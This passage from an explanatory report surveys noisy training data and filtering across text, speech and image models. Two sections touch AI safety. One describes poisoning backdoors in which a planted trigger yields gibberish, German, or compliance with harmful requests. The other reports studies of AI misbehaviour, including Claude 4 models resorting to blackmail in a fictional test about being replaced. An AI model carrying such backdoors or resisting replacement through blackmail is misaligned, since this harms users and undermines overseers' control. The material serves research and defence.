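The models trained on the most heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognizing toxic text. The model that was best at recognizing it was trained on a corpus with the least toxic pages removed.

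Having less data may explain some of the loss in question answering, but probably not all of it, because a different filter that kept only the 73% of pages most similar to books and encyclopedias raised performance by 1.2%. The cost of training allowed only one model per version, so differences of about 1% may be chance.

Toxic text also comes from the same sources as useful text. In the Pile, a corpus of 22 sources, books contain the most profanity and sexual content but also some of the best writing. Leaving books, 7% of the corpus, out of the training data lowered a combined measure of toxic output by 6.2%, but it also lowered the model's ability to recognize toxic text by 1.3%. Leaving out Wikipedia, only 2% of the corpus, raised toxic output by 4.2%. The toxicity of a model's output thus depends on the clean text in its training data as well as the toxic text.

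### Why some toxic data can make correction easier

Developers usually adjust a language model after training it on web text and before releasing it to users. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked how much toxic data is best in the training text if developers correct the model afterward. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of text from C4 and varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

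One of their corrections was steering. It looks for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates toxic from harmless text, and pushes the activations the other way while the model writes. This works well only if the direction stands for toxicity and little else. A network has far more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a concept i as

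E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for, say, medical vocabulary, a push of one unit against toxicity also shifts medical vocabulary by 0.8. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large.

The researchers used a miniature network to illustrate how the amount of data affects this overlap. The network had to represent 12 patterns in 4 dimensions, so at least one pair had to overlap by √(8/44) = 0.43 or more. Patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped with others the most. As the researchers added examples of the rare patterns, the overlap fell to about the level of the common ones. In the language models, simple classifiers that read the activations recognized toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average,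 when 25% of the models' training data was 4chan posts than when none was.

The next table compares the model trained without 4chan posts to the one trained on 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity is the Perspective score, from 0 to 100, of continuations of two sets of prompts. The log loss on ordinary web text measures how much a correction damages the model's general ability.

| Correction | 4chan share | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Log loss |
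|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 0% | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 10% | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium steering | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
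| Strong steering | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength is a little unfair, because steering damages the model trained on 4chan posts more. When both models have a similar loss (2.85 to 2.88), the 4chan-trained model still has a large advantage on the ToxiGen prompts (8.2 against 19.8), but none on the other set (14.3 against 13.3). The benefit of training on 4chan posts is clearest on both sets when steering is weak.

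The effect of the 4chan posts also depends on the kind of correction. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, the ToxiGen score was only slightly lower with 10% 4chan posts (37.6) than with none (39.3). After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, the score was 27.5 with 10% and 38.9 with none. At 20%, the scores began to rise again after both kinds of training.

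Toxic data helps only if its share is moderate and the developer applies a suitable correction afterwards. Without a correction, the model trained on 4chan posts is more toxic. The best share, around 10%, applies to a small model trained on about 20 billion tokens of clean text, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own by experiment. They also tested the models with 200 adversarial prompts. With strong steering, the attack succeeded in 46% of cases for the model trained only on clean text and 38.5% for the model trained on 4chan posts, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

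### Duplicated passages and page boilerplate

Unlike abusive text, boilerplate hardly varies in wording. In the 2021 paper *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence that appeared more than 60,000 times in C4. Models trained on such data copied more than 1% of their unprompted output word for word from it. When the researchers removed the duplicates and trained again, the models produced memorized text about a tenth as often.

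A language model may be unlikely to begin a cookie notice, but after the first few words it is almost certain to continue, as with the copied source sentences in Ott and colleagues' translation models. Deduplication removes the repeated copies, so the notice becomes as rare in the training data as any other sentence. It is less effective against text that changes slightly from page to page, such as a notice that includes the name of the website. A filter that compares whole documents also misses a line shared by pages that otherwise differ.

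Repetition within a document can also make a model write the same phrase over and over. *Repetition In Repetition Out*, a paper from 2023, found a strong correlation between these loops and repetition in the training text. Keeping the model from attending to repeated words during training made the loops much less frequent. Lists, menus and keyword spam are very repetitive, so leaving them in the data probably encourages loops as well as stock phrases.

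Newer pipelines try to remove boilerplate before it reaches the corpus. Older tools relied on hand-written rules about the structure of a page, and according to *Dripper* (2025), small language models were still largely unexplored for this task. The pipeline that *AICC* (2025) describes uses one with 0.6 billion parameters. It works in three steps:

1. Software divides the page into blocks and strips out code, headers and sidebars that rarely belong to the main text.
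2. The model labels each remaining block as main content or boilerplate.
3. Software rebuilds the page from the blocks labeled as main content.

This leaves faults inside the blocks. *ReScraper* (2026) points out that Dripper never edits within a line and does not judge whether the main text is worth learning from, even though a page's main content can be an advertisement. *ReScraper* therefore adds two stages to produce examples for training a cleaning model. First, a language model with 27 billion parameters deletes noise left in the text and marks worthless pages for removal. Another model then rewrites some of those pages into fluent prose. This rewriting creates a new risk, because any mistakes it introduces become part of the training targets.

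### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Damaged text can also survive as a plausible phrase. "Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper and commented on it online in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then found it in several others, most with authors from Iran.

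Magazinov suspected that a scanning error produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". In a two-column article from 1959, "vegetative" appears directly across from "electron microscopy", and software that reads straight across the page joins them. ZME Science reports that the phrase arose twice, independently. The second time was probably a translation error, since scanning electron microscopy is a real technique and the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. That would explain the Iranian papers. Language models are unlikely to have caused the earliest cases, because few scientists had used a chatbot at the time of the first complaint.

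In *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, Kevin Witzenberger of Queensland University of Technology told Freethink that his team found that GPT-3 produces the phrase and older models do not. The team concluded that it probably entered GPT-3's training data through Common Crawl. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced it too, which would make sense if both companies used Common Crawl. Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) describes Common Crawl as more than 9.5 petabytes of web data going back to 2008, and as one of the most important sources for generative models since GPT-3.

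The evidence for this route is circumstantial, because GPT-3 also differs from older models in size and in the rest of its data. But the theory of label noise makes it plausible that a few copies of the phrase were enough. Bacteriologists call growing cells vegetative and study them with electron microscopes, so a prompt on this subject may well lead the model to write "vegetative". If the corpus has few examples of what follows that word in similar contexts, a handful of wrong copies can make up a large share of them. The common phrase "scanning electron microscopy" does little to prevent the error, because it occurs after different words.

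The Conversation's *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025) calls the phrase a "digital fossil" and says it is nearly impossible to remove from the body of recorded knowledge. Now that people know about the phrase, a developer could easily delete it from a corpus, but it is harder to find similar phrases that no one has noticed.

### Tokens from spam pages

Spam can enter a language model's vocabulary before training starts. Developers build this vocabulary, a set of tokens, from a large sample of text. The usual method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighboring pieces that occurs most often, so a long phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common in the sample.

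*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) uses this to look for spam in OpenAI's unpublished data. The vocabulary that GPT-4o shares with several later OpenAI models contains more than 1,600 Chinese tokens of three or more characters. Some are phrases from advertisements for pornography or online gambling, so pages with these advertisements must have been common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary. The study tested its method on open corpora and estimated that 2% to 3% of the Chinese content in collections such as mC4, a multilingual version of C4, is polluted. Its estimates for GPT-4o cannot be checked against published figures.

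GPT-4o can't explain some of these tokens, even though the phrases were frequent in the text used to build its vocabulary. A developer can build the vocabulary from one sample of text and train the model on another. If OpenAI removed the spam from the training sample, the model would have a token for the phrase but almost no examples of its use. A spam token is therefore good evidence of what the vocabulary sample contained, but weaker evidence of what the model learned or will write.

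### How many documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to change a model's behavior. They trained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. They aimed to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

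They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. With 250 or 500 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. Their share of the smallest model's data was about 20 times as high, yet the attack worked equally well on both models. In another experiment, a trigger made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, and again the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share. The same was true when the researchers fine-tuned chat models to comply with harmful requests that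 contained a trigger.

A tiny share of the data can be enough because ordinary documents do not contain the trigger. Gibberish follows the trigger in every text that contains it, however large the rest of the corpus is (here, 260 billion tokens). By contrast, the random tokens in Ru and colleagues' experiment did little harm even at 20% of the data, because nothing in an ordinary prompt signaled that gibberish should follow.

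Accidental noise rarely has as clean a signal as planted documents. Suppose 250 web pages give the same wrong date for a battle. If 5,000 other pages give the right date, the wrong one appears on only 4.8% of the pages, and a model using greedy decoding will output the right one. If only 100 pages give the right date, it will output the wrong one. The 250 pages probably also differ in wording, which weakens the pattern further. The results for planted documents therefore suggest an upper limit on the damage that the same number of accidental errors can do, and 250 is not a general threshold above which errors become dangerous. Accidental errors are most like a planted trigger when an unusual context nearly always precedes the same wrong text, such as closing music before a subtitle credit.

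Planted behavior can also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the switch to German slowly became less reliable. The speed of this decline depended on how they had distributed the planted examples, though they could not explain why.

### Stories about misbehaving AI

Most chatbots operate under an instruction such as "You are an AI assistant". The web contains a great deal of text about AI systems, from science fiction to research on deception, and much of it describes systems that lie or resist being shut down. This text is accurate as a record of what the pages say, but if a model predicts its own next action partly from such descriptions, they could influence its behavior in the same way as other patterned targets in its training data.

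*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on datasets of about 550 billion tokens that differed only in their text about AI. For one model, the researchers removed every document flagged by a list of AI-related terms, roughly 9% of the data. For others, they added synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which an AI behaves badly or well in a difficult situation. Some models received these documents throughout training, where they made up about 1% of the data. Others received a tenth of that amount in a final stage that lasted less than 1% of training.

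The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it serves the AI against the interests of its developers or users. They had based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of these scenarios and held out another 1,503. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before and after later training (fine-tuning on conversations, then DPO).

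| Text about AI | Matched scenarios, before | Separate scenarios, before | Matched scenarios, after | Separate scenarios, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Bad behavior added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Bad behavior added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 39.0% |
| Good behavior added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
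| Good behavior added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 12.6% |

The first two rows are the most relevant to real web text. Removing it lowered the misaligned share by 14 percentage points on the matched scenarios, but by only 4 after the later training. With the instruction "You are an AI assistant", the remaining difference was about 10 points. Ignorance of the subject is unlikely to explain this, since a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time.

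Synthetic documents had much larger effects when they came last. Strangely, models that saw documents about bad behavior throughout training behaved better after the later training than models that saw ordinary web text instead. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure makes the behavior easier for later training to target, as in Li and colleagues' experiments with toxic posts. But they had the resources for only one training run per condition, and their error margins account only for variation in question wording. The rise from 44.7% to 50.8% could therefore reflect ordinary variation between runs, though the changes of 30 points or more are much less likely to.

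In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project doubts that such text has much influence on real systems. It discusses an earlier experiment in which documents about cheating on tasks made a model cheat more. The documents were added in a separate round of fine-tuning, where they stand out far more than they would in a huge corpus, and simple further training on the model's behavior removed most of the effect.

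A larger experiment supports part of this objection. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents to train versions of a model the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. OpenAI then trained them on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained on documents about good behavior still did best and the one trained on documents about bad behavior did worst, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set of documents. On agentic tasks, such as coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

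Anthropic got a more lasting effect with different documents. Its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test where an AI learns that a company is about to replace it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that the safety training did not cover such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about well-behaved AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of documents about these principles persisted through reinforcement learning.

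The two companies' results are compatible because the companies used different documents and different later training. OpenAI's later training rewarded only correct solutions to tasks, whereas Anthropic's rewarded harmless behavior and could reinforce what the documents had taught. Anthropic's success does not prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, since documents about good conduct might lower the blackmail rate whatever its cause. A direct test would be to train a model of that size without the stories and see whether it still blackmails people.

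## What filtering the data changes, and what it costs

Most of the errors described so far were already in the training data, so an obvious remedy is to delete the bad examples before training. Nearly all developers of web-scale models filter their data to some extent, and in most published tests this raises average accuracy. But a filter removes only the examples its score flags, and most scores measure how well a text matches its audio or image. Filters that use these scores catch misaligned pairs, which are largely random noise, more easily than patterned errors such as subtitle credits or parrot captions.

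### How the main filters work

The filters that need the least computation apply rules to the text. For image-text pairs, Buchanan and colleagues list the usual rules, which drop very short captions, tiny or corrupted images, captions in other languages, duplicates and malicious content. For speech, Ngo and colleagues compare each line of a transcript with the line before it. Two identical lines in a row suggest that a machine wrote the transcript, and the extra line can misalign the later text with the audio. Such rules are fast enough to filter millions of hours of audio, but someone has to think of each one.

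Speech developers also compare the transcript that came with a recording to one made by a machine:

1. A speech recognizer transcribes the recording.
2. Software calculates the word or character error rate between the two transcripts.
3. The developer discards the pair if the rate is above a cutoff.

Ngo and colleagues do this with a cutoff of 50% for whole transcripts and 70% for single segments, because a transcript with one bad stretch may be fine elsewhere. A subtitle credit is too short to change a whole transcript's score much, so it would pass the first check, as it probably passed Whisper's filters. The segment check would catch a credit over music, unless the recognizer had also learned to write the credit there.

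The standard way to filter image-caption pairs is a CLIP-score threshold. An existing CLIP model scores how well each caption fits its image, and the developer keeps the pairs above a fixed value, such as LAION-2B's 0.28, or a fixed share, often the top 30%. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) adds a step for captions that fit the image overall but may have a detail wrong. It keeps the 70% of pairs with the highest scores, then swaps single phrases in each caption and measures how much the score changes. From these, it keeps the pairs whose scores change most, which leaves half of the original collection.

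A learned quality classifier can grade image-caption pairs in place of the CLIP score. In *Trust the Model*, Toibazar, Al-Badawi and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate 5,000 pairs from 1 to 10, checked the ratings by hand, and fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters to imitate them. They used this model to grade 20,000 other pairs and kept the roughly 3,500 that scored at least 9. They then trained one captioning model on the kept pairs and another on all 20,000. Gemini judged the first model's caption to be closer to the reference for 297 of 500 images (59.4%). Some of this gain may come from using Gemini as the judge, since the filter was trained to imitate Gemini's ratings.

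### Speech: how much to throw away

Ngo and colleagues tested their filters one at a time. For each row of this table, they trained a 39-million-parameter model and averaged its word error rate over 14 sets of short recordings. All the data had already passed the check that both speech and text were English.

| Filter | Share of hours kept | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37.2% |
| Remove transcripts mostly in one case | 68.0% | 32.4% |
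| Remove repeated lines | 60.1% | 22.7% |
| Remove repeated lines and upper-case transcripts | 56.7% | 21.9% |
| Remove repeated lines, upper-case and lower-case transcripts | 47.0% | 22.6% |
| Compare with a machine transcript | 45.2% | 20.7% |

The simple check for repeated lines achieved most of what the transcript comparison did, and it kept more data. Once the repeated lines and upper-case transcripts were gone, removing the lower-case ones as well discarded almost 200,000 hours of data and made the model slightly worse. Combining filters also added little. The finished model of this size, trained on data that had passed all of the chosen filters, had an average rate of 20.5%, against 20.7% with the transcript comparison alone. Different filters probably remove many of the same transcripts. Larger models improved too, but the smallest one gained the most on short recordings, so the drop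 from 37.2% to 20.7% overstates what a large model would gain.

Discarding half of a speech collection is now common. *Granary* (2025), which describes a collection in 25 European languages labeled with the help of Whisper, reports that its pipeline kept 48% to 75% of the hours, depending on the source.

The strictest cutoff for filtering data is rarely the best one. In *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, Matsuura and Mimura trained a speech recognizer on all 90,000 hours of their Japanese data and used it to transcribe the same recordings. They then continued training on only clips whose labels were close enough to its output. They tested ten cutoffs, from a character error rate of 0% to 90%, against no cutoff. Cutoffs between 20% and 40% worked best, lowering the recognizer's error rate by up to 6.4% in relative terms, while cutoffs of 10% or less helped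 little.

Two examples show how a strict cutoff can discard good labels. One label, about the bending of a knee, included words that the speaker did not say in that clip, and it differed from the machine transcript by 25%. Another label correctly contained the word "sardine", but it differed from the transcript by 11.5% because the recognizer got that word wrong. A cutoff of 10% discards both clips, while a cutoff of 20% discards only the one with the incorrect label. The model already transcribes clips with a difference of 0% exactly as labeled, so it has little left to learn from them.

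Matsuura and Mimura also adapted the model to noisy places such as cafes by fine-tuning it on the 500,000 clips that sounded most similar. Its error rate there fell from 37.0% to 35.3% when they chose from clips with a difference of up to 30%, but rose to 37.9% when they chose only from perfect matches.

The right amount of filtering also varies between collections. In *On the Effects of Heterogeneous Data Sources on Speech-to-Text Foundation Models*, Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested filtering for OWSM, an open counterpart to Whisper trained on 25 public datasets. In 33 experiments, each on one dataset or group of languages, they trained small models after removing 0%, 5%, 15% or 25% of the examples, starting with those that agreed least with an existing recognizer. Removing 5% was best in 16 experiments, removing nothing in 13, and removing more in only 4. Most of these datasets had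 already gone through some quality control, so they had fewer bad labels to remove than raw web data.

### Images: from one score to many

Most research on filtering image-text pairs uses the benchmark introduced in *DataComp*. It provides a pool of up to 12.8 billion web pairs and fixes the model, the training procedure and the number of pairs processed during training, so that only the choice of data varies. At the largest scale, the best of the original filters kept 1.4 billion pairs. The model trained on them reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, 6.9 percentage points higher than with the unfiltered pool. OpenAI's CLIP reached 75.5% with the same architecture and amount of compute. The filter combined a CLIP-score threshold with a search for images similar to those in ImageNet, so some of the gain on ImageNet may come from selecting images that resemble the test images.

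Two follow-ups from 2023 changed how the score is computed. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang and colleagues trained a model specifically to filter, using a smaller collection of high-quality pairs, and found that a model's own accuracy is a poor guide to how well it filters. In *T-MARS*, Maini and colleagues painted over any text in an image before computing the CLIP score, so that a parrot caption could no longer pass just by matching that text. *T-MARS* is unusual among these image filters because it was designed to counter a particular patterned error.

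In *HQ-CLIP*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) repaired captions as well as filtering them. They had GPT-4o write 10,000 sample captions, fine-tuned a smaller vision-language model on these, and used it to write new captions for pairs that had passed Fang and colleagues' filter. The table shows average scores over DataComp's 38 tests. The first row is DataComp's combined filter, the best of the original filters at the largest scale, although a top-30% CLIP threshold did better on the smallest pool. The second row is from Wei and colleagues' reproduction of Fang and colleagues' filter.

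| Training data | Pool of 12.8 million | Pool of 128 million | Pool of 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp's combined filter | 14.4 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Data Filtering Networks | 17.1 | 36.8 | 55.9 |
| The same, with new captions and extra training losses | 20.0 | 41.1 | 58.6 |

Most of the improvement in the last step came from the new captions. With ordinary CLIP training on the middle pool, they brought the score to 39.9, and the extra losses added the remaining 1.2 points. When the captioning model was given the image without the old caption, the score was 38.7, so even noisy alt-text contains useful information that is hard to get from the picture. Training on the new captions alone worked less well than mixing them with the originals. Wei and colleagues suspect this is because machine-written captions are too similar to each other.

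Scores from different papers are not strictly comparable, because DataComp distributes links to images instead of the images themselves, and many of the links no longer work. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), which tests another learned classifier, reports that 22.3% of the links in the middle pool had stopped working by June 2024.

By 2026, software agents could do much of the trial and error. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, gave coding agents a pool of data and a fixed training pipeline and let them write a filter, read the test scores and revise the filter. On DataComp's smallest pool, an agent's filter clearly beat the top-30% CLIP threshold. In the main experiment, agents chose 10,000 of 665,000 examples for fine-tuning a vision-language model. The best agent averaged 33.7, compared with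 32.5 for the best of ten random selections and 33.3 for the better of two published methods. Most of its changes only adjusted how many examples came from each source. The agents also tuned their filters to the same scores that Kang and colleagues used to judge them, so an error that those tests don't measure would not have influenced the search.

### What the mathematics of filtering covers

Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that filtering helps in a simplified version of CLIP. In their model, each image and each text is a linear function of r hidden concepts, plus random noise. A share η of the pairs is correctly matched, meaning the image and text have the same concepts, and in the rest the two are independent. The encoders are also linear, and the error measures how far the directions they learn are from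 the true ones.

The filter has three steps. A first model trains on half of the data, scores the other half by similarity, and discards the pairs below a threshold. A second model then trains on what is left. With n pairs, and leaving out factors that are the same in each case, the errors are

without filtering: 1/(η√n)

with filtering: at most the smaller of 1/√(ηn) and r/√n

If a quarter of the pairs are matched, training without filtering gives about 4 times the error of training on the same number of perfectly matched pairs. With filtering, the error is at most about 2 times as large. Since the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, training without the filter would need four times as much data to reduce the error to that level.

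The bound r/√n does not depend on η, the share of matched pairs, although the proof needs more data when η is small. This is surprising because someone who knew which pairs were matched and kept only those would have an error of 1/√(ηn). The filter can do better because it also keeps mismatched pairs that happen to fit, such as a photo of one dog with the caption of another.

The theorem assumes the best threshold, which depends on the data and would have to be found by experiment. It also assumes that mismatches are random, in which case the error goes to zero with enough data, with or without filtering. The filter therefore makes learning faster but does not change what the model finally learns. This agrees with the earlier result that random mismatches do not change an ideal CLIP model's ranking of captions.

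The theorem doesn't cover patterned errors. If the first model has learned to read text printed in images, it will keep parrot captions, which repeat that text, in the second model's training data. Lin and colleagues and Westerhoff and colleagues found much the same with real CLIP scores.

### Why the best filter depends on compute

A strict filter leaves a small dataset, so the model has to train on the same examples many times. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal and colleagues argue that the best filter therefore depends on the training budget. The model learns less from a clean example with each repetition, and at some point it learns more from a new example of mediocre quality.

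Take a pool of 100 pairs, of which a filter keeps the best 30. Suppose a kept pair teaches the model 1 unit the first time, an average pair from the whole pool teaches 0.5, and each repetition teaches 30% less than the one before. The totals are then:

| Pairs seen in training | Training on the best 30 | Training on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 50 |
| 200 | 91 | 85 |
| 400 | 99 | 127 |
| 800 | 100 | 157 |

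Nicolicioiu and colleagues found the same reversal in real training. They compared training on all 11.5 million pairs still available in DataComp's smallest pool with training on only the 30% that OpenAI's CLIP scored highest. After 12.8 million pairs, counting repeats, the filtered data gave an average score of 15.8 on 38 tests, compared with 13.5 for the full set. After eight times as much training, the filtered data was behind, with 17.3 compared with 19.0. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 30 times, but each pair in the full set only 9 times. The averages have margins of error of about one point, but the difference on ImageNet is clearer, at 7.3% for the filtered data and 9.0% for the full set.

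DataComp found that the ranking of filters was largely the same at all four of its scales. This is consistent with the reversal, because DataComp's training budget grows in proportion to the pool. With a filter that keeps 30% of the pairs, the model sees each remaining pair about three times at every scale, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens after 30 repetitions.

One way around the trade-off is to show the model good pairs more often without discarding the rest. When Nicolicioiu and colleagues added a second copy of the top 30% to the full data, long training gave an average of 19.6 and an ImageNet accuracy of 9.8%. Their own method, Self-Filtering, does this without help from an existing CLIP model:

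1. Train a new model on all the data for a while.
2. Score every pair with this model and pick the top 30% or 40%.
3. Add a second copy of the picked pairs to the full dataset, and continue training on a sample from the result.
4. Repeat the last two steps, so that a difficult pair rejected early can still be picked later.

The method reached 9.4% to 9.6% on ImageNet. Its averages of 19.2 and 19.5 are too close to the unfiltered data's 19.0 to count as an improvement.

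The compute needed to train the filter matters too. In another experiment, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained four models in a row from scratch, each on data chosen by the one before, and the average rose from 13.5 to 15.6. A single model trained on all the data for the same total number of steps reached 18.4. A developer who can download a good filter doesn't have to do this extra training, because someone else has already done it.

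Repetition seems to do less harm in speech. Ngo and colleagues trained a 74-million-parameter model on sets of filtered audio ranging from 50,000 to 1 million hours, keeping the total amount of training the same. Twenty times as much data lowered the word error rate on short recordings by only 2.1 percentage points. They suggest that the model may have been too small to benefit from more data. Matsuura and Mimura also avoid much of the conflict by training their model on the full variety of recordings first and the cleaner ones afterwards.

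### Whose words and pictures the filters remove

Filters remove different groups' writing at different rates. C4's developers deleted every page that contained a word from a banned list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge and colleagues, 2021) reports that this rule removed 42% of the documents that a classifier labeled as African American English and 32% of those it labeled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labeled as White-aligned English. Automatic dialect labels are unreliable for single documents, but labeling mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

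Filtering images by CLIP score has a similar effect. Hong and colleagues, in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), examined DataComp's CLIP filter and found that it excluded data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. Some of these groups were already rare in the unfiltered pool. In *No Filter* (2024), Pouget and colleagues compared image-text models trained on English captions with ones trained on captions in all languages. The English-only models did worse on pictures from poorer households and from other cultures, but better on ImageNet and similar tests. Training on the unfiltered data first and then on English data recovered much of the cultural knowledge without lowering scores on those tests.

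A filter that relies on a speech recognizer is more likely to remove speech that the recognizer transcribes badly. Tian and colleagues measured how much their existing model's output differed from the labels in Common Voice, a collection in which volunteers read sentences aloud. The average difference was 5.1% for a group of languages that includes Belarusian and 58.7% for a group that includes Latvian. Because the speakers read from a given text, most of this gap must come from the recognizer. A 40% cutoff for all languages would keep nearly all of the first group and probably delete much of the second. Tian and colleagues avoided this by removing a fixed share of each group.

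The same problem affects dialects within a language. Ngo and colleagues measured Whisper large-v3's word error rate at 2.0% on clear audiobook recordings and 18.7% on CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers. Conversation is harder to transcribe than read speech, so dialect explains only part of the difference. Still, a filter that compares transcripts with a recognizer's output would reject a larger share of correct transcripts for such interviews than for audiobooks. Ngo and colleagues did not measure whether their filter did this.

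Filtering with an older model can also remove data about recent topics. Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that OpenAI's CLIP is bad at finding images related to Covid-19 or the game Wordle, both of which became known after it was trained. If CLIP gives image-text pairs on these topics low scores, a model trained on the data it selects will also learn little about them.

### When the average hides the behavior

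Most of these studies judge a filter by average accuracy, which can stay the same while an unwanted behavior changes greatly. Tian and colleagues' full-size model is the clearest example. Its predecessor was trained on long recordings with parts of the speech missing from the transcript, and it learned to skip speech at random. To remove such recordings, Tian and colleagues discarded between 15% and 45% of each of the three worst-affected datasets. Including smaller cuts to other datasets, they removed 15% of all their data. The average word error rate on nine English test sets was 8.5% both before and after filtering.

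On long recordings, however, the share of words that the model left out fell by between 53% and 67%. On those from GigaSpeech, it fell from 9.3% to 3.7%, and the word error rate fell from 17.8% to 13.9%. Tian and colleagues had also restored punctuation in the training text, but smaller experiments with filtering alone gave similar improvements. Across eleven tests in other languages, the average error rate barely changed, from 16.9% to 17.0%, but the rate for Polish rose from 28.5% to 31.7%.

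In Zolkepli's fine-tuning example, Whisper large-v3 and a Malaysian version of Whisper large-v2 both have a word error rate of 3.5% on clear English audiobooks, but they differ in two ways that this score doesn't reflect. On 42 clips of room tone, large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% and the Malaysian version for 35.7%. The Malaysian version had also become nearly useless in most other languages, with a typical character error rate of 105%, compared with 7.5% for large-v3.

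An average can also exaggerate a rare failure. Another Malaysian model had a word error rate of 60.7% on real Malaysian speech, but the rate was 33.9% without the roughly 1% of clips on which the model fell into a loop. A filter that removed whatever caused the loops would look like a large general improvement, even though it changed very few transcripts.

Only a few filtering studies measured the unwanted behavior itself alongside general performance:

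| Study | What the filter removed | General performance | Unwanted behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Speech that disagreed most with its label | English WER unchanged at 8.5% | 53% to 67% fewer skipped words in long recordings |
| Lee and colleagues | Duplicated text | Same or better | About a tenth as much memorized text |
| *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* | Toxic pages, with the strictest cutoff | Question answering down 2.7% | Less toxic output |
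| Westerhoff and colleagues | Image-text pairs with low CLIP scores | Objects without a visible misleading word still about 98% correct | Objects next to a misleading word correct in 71.2% of photographs, down from 88.7% |

The first three filters targeted the error that the study measured, and all three reduced it. The CLIP filter targeted mismatched captions but made a different error more common, and a test without misleading words would have missed that increase. Tice and colleagues also used a targeted filter, which removed text about AI, but most of its effect disappeared after later training.

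We lack evidence on whether filtering made these models less likely to invent speech, that is, to output text for silence, because Ngo and colleagues, like Matsuura and Mimura, report error rates only on recordings that contain speech. Testing this would take little work, since counting outputs on clips without speech, as Wang and colleagues did, requires no transcripts.

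## Errors passed on through machine-made labels

A filter can only select from the labels a collection already has. When too few are good, developers often have an existing model write new ones. Researchers call this model the teacher and the model trained on its labels the student.

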